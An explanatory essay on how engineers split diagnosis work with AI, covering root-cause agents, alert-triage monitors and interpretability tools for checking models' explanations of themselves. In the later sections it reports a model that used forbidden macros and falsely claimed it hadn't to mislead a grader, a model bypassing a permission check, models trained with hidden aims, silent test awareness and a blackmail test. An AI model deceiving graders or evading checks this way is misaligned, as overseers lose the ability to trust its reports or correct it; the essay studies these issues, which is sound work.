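# Human–AI division of labour in explaining complex systems: the AI as explanatory tool and the human as interpreter of uncertain cases

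## Two ways to divide the work of explaining

People who run a power grid or a large website often have to explain why it did something unexpected, and more and more of them use AI to do so. They can divide this work with the AI in two ways. The AI can serve as an explanatory tool, answering a person's questions about how the system works internally. Or it can sort the cases the system produces, handle those it recognises and pass the rest to a person, who interprets them. Engineers already use both arrangements, sometimes within one product.

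Complexity makes the help necessary. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described a complex system, roughly, as having very many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". Someone who knows every part and the laws governing their interaction may still struggle to work out what the whole will do. In practice, a system is complex when its behaviour depends on so many interacting parts that no one can follow it by inspecting them one at a time.

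### A payment service begins to fail

Suppose an online shop's payment service consists of forty small programs. One checks the card, another screens for fraud, and several connect to banks. They call one another over a network thousands of times a minute. One afternoon, some customers' payments stop going through.

In the first arrangement, an engineer asks an AI which component caused the failure and why. The AI reads the programs' records (logs, response times, traces of which program called which). It might answer that the fraud screen has run out of database connections, so the card check times out waiting for it. The engineer can ask a follow-up question, look at the database, or decide the answer is wrong.

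In the second arrangement, an AI monitor has been running all along. It receives thousands of alerts a day. Most are familiar, such as a disk that fills up every Thursday or a bank that goes offline at night for maintenance, and the monitor closes these itself. On the afternoon of the failure, it also receives thirty alerts that it cannot classify and passes them to the engineer, who has to work out what they mean.

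| | AI as explanatory tool | Human as interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The engineer, with a question | The monitor, when it cannot classify an alert |
| What passes between them | A question goes to the AI; a suspected cause and reasons come back | An alert and its evidence go to the engineer; a reading of them comes back |
| Who supplies the meaning | The AI proposes it and the engineer accepts or rejects it | The engineer |
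| Who decides | The engineer | The monitor for alerts it recognises, the engineer for the rest |

It helps to keep these rows separate. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise distinguish who starts a task, who oversees it and who has final authority. In the right-hand column, the engineer has final authority only over alerts that arrive. The monitor's decision to withhold an alert is also final, because if it classifies a real fault as Thursday's full disk, the engineer never hears of it.

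Some people want an AI to sort cases without closing any. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), developers asked for a customer-support assistant that classifies tickets, finds similar resolved ones and drafts a reply, but doesn't send anything by itself. They also didn't want AI to change live systems without human authority. This keeps each decision with a person, but it also means a person has to look at each ticket.

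### The arrangements in use

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested a simple version of the first arrangement, with one question and no follow-up. They gave AI agents 90 recorded failures from systems built of small programs, like the payment service, and counted how often an agent's first answer named a component at fault. Random choice would do so 5.5% of the time. Three simple set-ups that did not prescribe the model's steps averaged 65 to 77% across three mid-tier models. Five published agents, whose designers had fixed more of the investigation in advance, scored 16 to 53%, and statistical methods without a language model scored 6 to 39%.

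In one of the cases, shoppers saw errors on a store's front end when they used their carts. In the cart program's logs, a message that the inventory program had refused a connection appeared 43 times before the incident and 609 times during it, while the number of messages confirming stock fell from 3,205 to zero. The model identified inventory as the source and explained that it had refused the cart's calls, so the cart returned an error, which the front end displayed. An engineer who started at the front end would have been two programs away from the fault. One of the published agents follows built-in procedures, and it misses this kind of evidence when the procedure it picks has no step for reading logs.

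The score counts only the name, though. An agent that picked inventory for a bad reason would get full marks.

The second arrangement has been tested most in computer security, where teams receive large numbers of alerts, many of them false. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' past actions, closes harmless alerts itself and escalates critical ones. Such a system may close alerts about real attacks by mistake. In tests reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a model with a plain prompt dismissed 91 real attacks. A more elaborate system, AIDA, recovered 86 of them. It cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds per alert with GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. AIDA still missed all three alerts from one type of attack, though three alerts are too few to draw much of a conclusion.

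AACT and AIDA both escalate alerts that look dangerous, which are not always the ones they cannot classify. A monitor can label an alert an attack with high confidence, and it can fail to classify an alert that turns out to be harmless. Human interpretation matters most for the alerts the monitor cannot classify, but a system that ranks alerts purely by danger may never show them to anyone.

*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes a system at Adobe's online shop that falls between these two approaches. When an alert arrives, one AI agent searches the logs and proposes a cause, and a second checks whether the evidence supports it. If five rounds of checking produce no satisfactory result, the system sends the engineer its best hypothesis, tagged as uncertain. Over twelve weeks and 250 alerts, the system took an average of 2.3 minutes to produce a diagnosis, compared with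 18.4 minutes for the company's engineers. It located the fault correctly 88.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the engineers. The engineers' figures come from similar alerts before the system went live, not the same ones, so although the time saving is convincing, the six-point lead in accuracy is much less so. Bharadwaj and Tu give no separate accuracy for the tagged alerts, so the paper doesn't show whether the tag picks out the cases that need a person.

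### Explanation, interpretation and opacity

Suppose the shop's monitor learns to predict that payments will fail within ten minutes whenever a certain queue grows past a certain length. The prediction could be right every time and the engineer might still not know why the queue grows or whether emptying it would help. An explanation identifies what caused the failure, which gives the engineer something to change. A method can often give the right answer without explaining the failure. Bi and colleagues mention audits of earlier collections of failures, where methods that read none of the system's records scored well on some collections, presumably by guessing whichever component usually breaks.

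Classification and interpretation differ in a similar way. Classifying a case means putting it in an existing category, while interpreting it means saying what is going on and why it matters, which may include saying that a category is missing. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of how engineers sort faults, explains that the distinction matters because engineers can reuse an established repair for a recurring problem but need to investigate an unfamiliar one. The two tasks can overlap, as when an engineer reads a strange alert and says "that's the old certificate problem in a new place", which takes some interpretation but puts the alert in an existing category.

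Both arrangements also have to deal with opacity, which means that a system's users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. In *Opacity thought through*, a philosophical paper on computer simulations, Beisbart (2021) starts from the idea that a method is opaque if it is disposed to resist knowledge and understanding. Some of that resistance depends on the person, since an engineer who joined last week can follow less of the payment service than the one who wrote it. But in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the person's limitations.

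The engineer can't follow the AI's workings either, so the payment example contains two opaque systems. A person who uses an AI as an explanatory tool is using one opaque system to account for another, while a person who uses it as a monitor relies on an opaque system to pick out what deserves attention.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A monitor can fail to classify an alert because the alert fits more than one category or because it resembles nothing in the monitor's training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can withhold an answer, calls the first kind of refusal ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection.

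Suppose the shop's calls to a bank time out. In the past, half of such alerts came from trouble at the bank and half from the shop's own network, and the recorded measurements look the same either way, so a thousand more examples would not help. A person may be able to find the cause another way, for instance by calling the bank. Hendrickx and colleagues also call a case ambiguous when a model gets it wrong because the model is too simple for the true pattern, as when it draws a straight line where the real boundary curves. An engineer might not find those cases ambiguous at all.

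Now suppose the shop starts accepting a new digital wallet, and the wallet's software writes error messages of a kind the monitor has never processed. Such novelty has many sources. No training set covers every situation, systems drift over time, sensors break, and attackers sometimes construct inputs to mislead a classifier. Examples of the new kind of error would help eventually, but there are none on the first afternoon, and the engineer may have to invent the category.

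A monitor that catches ambiguity can easily miss novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out one simple rule, which withholds the model's answer when the probability it gives its top category is below a fixed threshold. An alert that sits between two known categories will tend to fall below the threshold, but a wallet error might not, because the model has to divide its probability among the categories it has and may give nearly all of it to "bank offline" when nothing else comes close. Whether anyone can take such a probability at face value depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy.

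### What people do better, and what machines do better

Engineers were asking how to divide work between people and machines long before AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report for the US Air Navigation Development Board that compared people and machines on eleven abilities. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general principle) and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

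A designer could take the second arrangement almost directly from that list, giving the repetitive sorting to the machine and the unusual cases to a person with judgment. The first arrangement conflicts with the list because it has the machine find one cause in a mass of logs. That task is close to what the report meant by inductive reasoning, which it said no known machine could do. The report added that the abilities of later machines could not be foreseen.

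De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a good approximation. They take its central rule to be to automate a function only if the machine does it better. They grant that machine learning has brought induction to computers, but they still expected people in highly automated systems to keep track of the bigger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. The diagnosis results from 2026 make that expectation harder to maintain, at least for software faults. Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, use the term "zone of uncertainty" for the situation in which a model performs so close to the level of experts that it is unclear who should do what. Adobe's figures suggest that fault-finding is now in this zone.

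Other critics object to the comparison itself. According to de Winter and Dodou, Dekker and Woods argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list, because each new machine changes what its users are good and bad at. Fitts himself came to a similar view, and in 1962 he called the effort of making the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

In the report, Fitts and his co-authors also warned that a person cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without an adequate understanding of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. This warning bears more directly on the payment service than the list does. An engineer who receives thirty strange alerts after a monitor has quietly closed nine thousand others may be unable to make sense of the thirty without seeing the nine thousand.

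### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree rather than assign the whole job to a person or a machine. They also stressed that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

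Researchers disagree about how much the scheme predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning accept Kaber's criticism that models based on how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that adjusting the models can address some of the criticism. The dispute matters less when the scheme is used only to describe which parts of a job the machine has taken over.

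An explanatory tool automates the first two stages heavily and the last two little or not at all. Adobe's handling of one recurring alert, which fires when a web page contains badly formed text, comes close to this, except that the alert starts the agent without an engineer having to ask. The agent finds the faulty fragment, the language version and the line with the error, which cut the average diagnosis time from 13.3 minutes to 1.8. An engineer then corrects the text and republishes it. For some other faults, the agent can also carry out repairs such as restarting a job, with a person confirming where necessary, so the automation extends to the fourth stage.

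In the human-as-interpreter arrangement, the position on the scale of automation varies from one alert to the next. When the monitor recognises an alert, it may go through all four stages alone, down to closing the alert or applying the usual repair. Otherwise, it gathers the evidence, perhaps does part of the analysis, and stops. The monitor sets the degree of automation each time, using a rule that someone chose before the alerts came in.

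## Asking an AI how a system works

When an engineer asks an AI why payments are failing, the answer depends a good deal on what the AI looks at before it replies. A model given only the question can do little more than list common causes. In recent tests, researchers give an AI agent a failed system's records and tools, and let it choose what to inspect.

### From the question to an answer

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test by deliberately breaking two working systems: an online shop with 11 programs, and a rail-booking system called TrainTicket with 41, about as many as the imaginary payment service. For each of 754 faults, they saved what an engineer's usual tools would have returned at the time, so every agent could investigate exactly the same failure. Of the agent's twelve tools, some fetch logs or alerts, one lists the programs that a given program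 depends on, one tests whether a connection works, and one opens source code.

One TrainTicket case starts with a report that payments are failing, with nothing to suggest that a database is involved. The agent has to look up what the payment program depends on, choose the order program from the list, and ask for its logs. Those logs show that the database is rejecting writes because it is in read-only mode. To answer fully, the agent must name the database, say what is wrong with it, and explain how that stops a payment. An agent can easily get only part of this right. Wang and colleagues found agents blaming an application for a database error because the error appeared in that application's logs.

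Bi and colleagues recorded every step of an agent working on the shopping-cart failure described earlier. This agent could write its own database queries to search the logs and measurements, and it ran 31 of them. It listed the tables, then counted failed calls by program, which led it to the cart. A search for error messages returned 1,291 lines in which the cart had failed to connect to the inventory program. The agent then checked the inventory program's traffic and found that requests had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to 109 in the first 30 seconds of the fault, and then to zero.

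That last check mattered because inventory had logged no errors itself. Another agent, mABC, follows the chain of calls and examines only the calls each program receives. It stopped at the cart because it has nothing to examine when a program receives no calls.

An agent can also run small experiments. In one TrainTicket case, it tried the database address in a program's settings, saw the connection fail, and correctly concluded that the port number was wrong. It never looked up the right number, so an engineer would still have had to find it. Experiments can also mislead agents. Wang and colleagues describe agents that test a connection on the wrong port and mistake the resulting failure for part of the fault.

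An engineer would normally follow up on the first answer. In the payment case, they might ask whether the order program began to fail before or after the database stopped accepting writes, or whether a full disk could produce the same messages. The agent then looks for evidence to answer each question, and what it finds may change the diagnosis.

### How often the answer is right

In the tests by Bi and colleagues, the first component named by the most accurate set-up was at fault in 88.9% of cases. This set-up used Codex, a general coding agent, with the model GPT-6.1 Sol, and each case took 277 seconds and cost about 26 cents. Codex with a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, reached 68.9% for less than a cent per case.

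The cheaper model was also inconsistent. Over three runs on the same 90 cases, it scored 62%, 69% and 76% with Codex, and it got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was 7 to 8%. An engineer could ask the cheaper model three times for under three cents and see whether the answers agree, though Bi and colleagues didn't test whether answers that agree are more likely to be correct.

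Scores also depend heavily on the test. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), frontier models scored below 50% on diagnosing failures as recently as May. Wang and colleagues count an answer as right only if it names both the component and the type of fault. The best of the eleven mostly older models they tested scored 78% on the shop and 68% on TrainTicket. The models did worst on slowdowns. On TrainTicket, where a network delay can spread through many programs that all look healthy, the best model diagnosed only 29% of the performance faults, and GPT-5 diagnosed none.

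Wang and colleagues also listed the facts an agent would need to establish each diagnosis, and checked whether it had collected them. GPT-5 gave a correct answer on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases, close to half of its correct answers. They then read 100 such investigations from three models. In 73, the model had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. Another 22 were more or less guesses. In the other five, the model had reached the cause by a valid route that was not on the list.

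In one of the shop cases, a program's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent reported that someone had put an artificial delay in the code. It was right, as the file contained an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent had never opened the file.

After a correct guess like that one, the engineer still has to find the line that needs changing. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 investigations with the routes by which faults had actually spread. Agents were better at listing the affected programs than at working out how the fault had passed from one to the next, even when they named the right source. Lu and colleagues cite a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, another collection of failures, where 76.0% of agents found the right program and 61.5% followed a verified path to it.

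More thorough investigation can make an agent's diagnoses more accurate. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in a basic set-up and in Codex, with the same limit on tool calls. On TrainTicket, the share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, and accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Having the agent review its own diagnosis in the basic set-up barely changed either figure, which suggests that "are you sure?" is a weak follow-up question. Lu and colleagues had more success adding checks for particular mistakes, such as ignoring evidence the agent had already found. These checks raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the set-up. None of these tests had a person ask the follow-up questions, so it is hard to say how much an engineer's questions would add.

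### When the system is itself an AI model

Suppose the payment service's fraud screen is a language model, and it starts refusing honest customers. The logs record which orders it refused but not why, because each decision comes from a very large calculation that no programmer wrote step by step. The engineer can still ask the model why it refused an order.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should develop this kind of conversation into a method. By agentic interpretability they mean a method that "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process". It has three properties:

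- **Proactive help.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question.
- **Several turns.** The person comes to understand the model over a long exchange in which each side can ask for clarification.
- **A model of the other party on each side.** The AI keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the person form a better picture of how the AI behaves.

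In the fraud screen example, the engineer might say that they know networks well but little about fraud. The model could then explain the fraud terms, point out that many of the refused orders went to new addresses, and give the engineer a few more orders to judge. If the engineer can predict what the model will do with orders that didn't come up in the conversation, they have learned something about it. Kim and colleagues suggest prediction as one way to measure success, but they offer hypothetical examples and no experiment.

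Kim and colleagues contrast this with inspective interpretability, which opens the model up. A researcher might measure which parts of the input affected a decision, list the training examples that influenced it most, or trace the internal steps that led to it. These methods don't require the model to explain itself. Kim and colleagues don't want to replace them and suggest that inspection could supply evidence for the conversation.

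Models often can't explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state its rules. They suggest that a person and the model can work out the explanation together, with the person proposing hypothetical cases and the model responding to them. This should work fairly well for finding out what the model does, but it is a less convincing way to find out why, since the person sees only more behaviour.

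A model might also mislead people on purpose. Kim and colleagues reply that, at the time of writing, most advanced models did not consistently show severe, open deception, so people should learn what they can while models are mostly cooperative. They accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and that inspection suits safety-critical work better. They also propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers talk to a model while changing its internals, such as by cutting a connection, and ask it to explain the effect. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers measured inside it.

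The first reply holds only as long as models stay cooperative. Surgery seems more promising, but a model that is merely confused about itself could fail the same test as one that lies. The third property makes deception more worrying, because an AI that tracks what someone misunderstands can more easily choose a false explanation they would accept.

Another objection is that a conversation depends on who is asking, whereas an inspective method usually produces a record that other people can examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like meeting notes, which people can then correct. This gives colleagues something to read, but the model whose account is in doubt writes the summary, which may not include what anyone tested.

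Kim and colleagues largely concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour. They say it is less complete but allows interaction, and would be an inefficient way to find every mechanism behind something like deception. An engineer could have a very helpful conversation with the fraud screen about addresses and never learn that it also refuses certain surnames.

### A chat program with four tools

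A person can also ask one AI about another. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program for examining a language model without writing code. One language model rewords the user's question, and a router picks the tool whose description most closely matches the reworded question. Two of the four tools display internal activity, one searches research literature, and one tests for toxic or biased output. The model that reworded the question then explains the result in ordinary language.

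In their example, a user uploads the model Llama 2 and asks how it treats the word "she" in a sentence. The user hasn't supplied one, so the program makes up a sentence about a woman called Maria who goes to the library. One tool computes the model's attention, roughly the weight it gives to each of the other words as it processes "she", and the program displays and explains the pattern. When the user then asks about gender bias, the router switches to the bias tool, which runs a set of prompts through the model and scores the replies.

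The score in the second answer measures what the model writes, not its internals. A user who doesn't know the tools could easily miss the difference, because both answers appear in the same chat and in the same style. Prasai and colleagues present the program as a demonstration. They don't measure how often the router chooses the right tool or whether users understand their models better afterwards, and they list more precise routing as future work.

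### Testing descriptions of a feature

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which does more of the investigation itself. InterpAgent works with features, patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a recognisable kind of text. A language model can have thousands of them in each layer, so a user rarely knows which one to ask about.

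If the user asks for features related to Spanish, one part of the system runs Spanish and other prompts through the model and records how active each feature is. A statistical test then picks out the features that are clearly more active on the Spanish prompts. A second part proposes descriptions of one of these features. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them all, and scores the description on seven measures. It then revises the description to address low scores.

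The first description of one feature covered expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that it had missed the main thing, informal French. For another feature, descriptions about computer code did about as well as descriptions about medical research, and the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first description of each feature with up to four revisions. A revision ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the first description ranked first more often than any single round of revision did. The rankings are therefore weak evidence that revising helps, although the French example suggests that it sometimes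 does.

Other results are more persuasive. In a different kind of model, the agent found components that other researchers had already identified by hand. In a safety test, it looked for a feature connected with hazardous content and then pushed the model's activity in the opposite direction. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but still answered harmless ones and refused an unrelated illegal one. Although this is only one demonstration, it tests the supposed cause by changing it and looking for the effect.

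InterpAgent also logs each prompt, score and intervention. The log answers the objection about shared records better than a summary does, because a second researcher can repeat the tests and disagree with the description. InterpAgent doesn't help much with behaviour that nobody thought to look for, since the user has to supply groups of prompts to compare.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no question in advance. As a language model processes text, it represents its state at each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. The autoencoder translates this list into a few short paragraphs of English.

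It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation, h, and writes a description, z. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a new activation, AR(z). Training pushes both parts to make the squared distance between the two activations, ‖h − AR(z)‖², as small as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

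FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructors for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

If the reconstructor can rebuild most of an activation from the text, the text must carry a lot of information about it. But the reconstructor and the part that writes the text could develop a private code. In some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score rose, so the researchers began training both parts on ordinary summaries first. They also tested the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

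The researchers also checked whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended its second line with "mouse" or "house".

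The method has helped explain a real fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

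The descriptions also contain many mistakes. They may quote sentences that the text never contained, or name a particular king when the text only mentions the dynasty. People can catch these errors by reading the original text, but not false statements about the model's reasoning, and the verbalizer might add inferences that the activation doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust statements more when they recur across neighbouring words. They then look for confirmation by other methods.

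Even so, the method avoids one part of the deception problem, because nobody has to ask the model under study for an honest account. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. In the descriptions of its activations, that line was described as a way to mislead the grader. The case also weakens Kim and colleagues' first reply, which relied on models being mostly cooperative.

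Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which an AI agent investigated a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden aim. The agent uncovered the aim in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data that had implanted the aim. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the agent still failed in most attempts. These results don't show whether such tools work better than reading what a model has written.

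The autoencoder also picked up signs that models recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic found these signs on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspected it was being tested.

The autoencoder can miss things too. It writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, so running it on all of a long text is impractical and researchers have to choose where to look. For the figures on test awareness, they sampled 50 tokens from each response. In a test where the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, this method detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model openly stated it. Sampling probably explains most of that shortfall, but the descriptions did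 not mention the suspicion even right next to the passages where the model stated it.

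## Checking whether the AI's explanation is true

A model can give a sensible reason for an answer even when something else produced the answer. One user asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues moved it to the end (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026), the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs.

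A model's explanation of its own reasoning can look right even when it is false. Language models learn from human writing what a good reason sounds like, but their later training mostly rewards accuracy about the outside world rather than about the model itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that this may be why models describe themselves badly.

A reader can check whether an explanation is plausible (convincing to them), faithful (it names the factors that actually produced the behaviour), and useful for predicting what the system will do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility from faithfulness with the example of a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge believes it, with legal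 consequences.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed counterfactual simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is for prediction. A person reads a model's answer and explanation, then works out what the model would answer to a different input. An explanation can do well on this measure and still be unfaithful. Suppose the shop's fraud screen refuses orders with a certain style of postcode, and nearly all new addresses have one. The explanation "It refuses new addresses" would predict most refusals but give the wrong cause.

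### Changing the supposed cause

A counterfactual test changes one supposed cause and checks whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, to explain an animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually answered 2 to 9. One possible explanation is that the parameter names misled the model, since "max" sounds like the top of the range.

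The test starts with a yes/no question that a second model can answer from any single response: does the response treat max as the upper limit? The researchers' system collected 30 responses to the original script, renamed the parameters a and b, left everything else alone, and collected 30 more. The error appeared in 26 of the original responses and 1 of the new ones:

change in error rate = 1/30 − 26/30 ≈ −83 percentage points

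Repeated runs are necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes tests that rely on single outputs for this reason. With 30 responses on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of 83 points.

The system also tried other edits:

| Change to the prompt | Approximate error rate |
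|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed (to a) | 17% |
| Only min renamed (to offset) | 7% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added saying what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |

These results show that the names made a large difference for this model and this function, and that the error mostly occurs only when both names are present. If Gemma had only memorised something about the words "max" and "min", then "upper" and "lower", which also suggest limits, shouldn't have caused many errors.

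The test doesn't show how the names affected the calculation inside the model, or whether other models make the same mistake. It also doesn't show that the names were the only cause, since asking for bugs halved the error rate. In its written report, the system treated that result as evidence against another hypothesis, that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code to be helpful, but a drop of 44 points seems too large to dismiss so easily. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these written explanations to be partly wrong, and use only the measured outcomes as ground truth.

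An edit can also change an answer just by disturbing the text. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models which candidate they had ruled out and what fact was missing from its profile. He then added either a sentence supplying that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one group of three models, the missing fact moved the choice to that candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57), but a second group showed no significant difference. His clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had named than in one it had never mentioned. Without an irrelevant edit to the same profile as a control, a tester could mistake the effect of any edit for support for the stated reason.

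### CHIVE and the tools that read activations

The Gemma example comes from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), the system that Karvonen and colleagues built to run such tests automatically. It has four steps:

1. CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags behaviour that looks unexpected and occurs at least 30% of the time.
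3. An agent runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour, editing the prompt and measuring how the rate changes.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE keeps the investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation costs about $1.90. The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more, and false if it moved it by 15 or less. After they removed vague mechanisms, results that didn't repeat and edits that changed several things at once, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

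They then gave each claim to a predictor agent, a language model that reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural language autoencoder describes them in English, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels. The agents could not edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would be running the experiment, or close to it.

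The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the agent had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
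| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools beat reading only the conversation. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as with Gemma, and when they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering. More tool calls didn't help, nor did having another model improve the agents' instructions overnight. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

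They think the main problem is that the tools describe the suspected cause and the behaviour but almost never connect them. The autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link for only three of the 479 claims where the edit mattered. Weaker clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the conversation.

The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the agent. In one case, the user hadn't named a streaming channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The agent without the autoencoder had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting.

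The same kinds of tools have helped uncover hidden aims that researchers trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such training often leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for those concepts. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, the cause is usually some detail of the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out.

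They also question how much the autoencoder helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian. They described the behaviour to two older models without giving the cause, which was faulty training data. Opus 4.1 included this cause in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 out of 10. So the autoencoder may have confirmed an idea that the researchers could have reached without it.

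In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues argue that these results don't settle whether the tools help with harder cases. Anyone who can run Gemma can check a CHIVE claim directly, but researchers most need the tools when no such check exists, for instance to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. Sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may also leave clearer traces than a mistake about parameter names. And investigators often want to know what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour.

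This is a fair defence, but Karvonen and colleagues weaken its last point themselves. Evidence from a tool that a model considered its bypass of a permission check legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone had it considered the bypass illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and they conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive evidence for now.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

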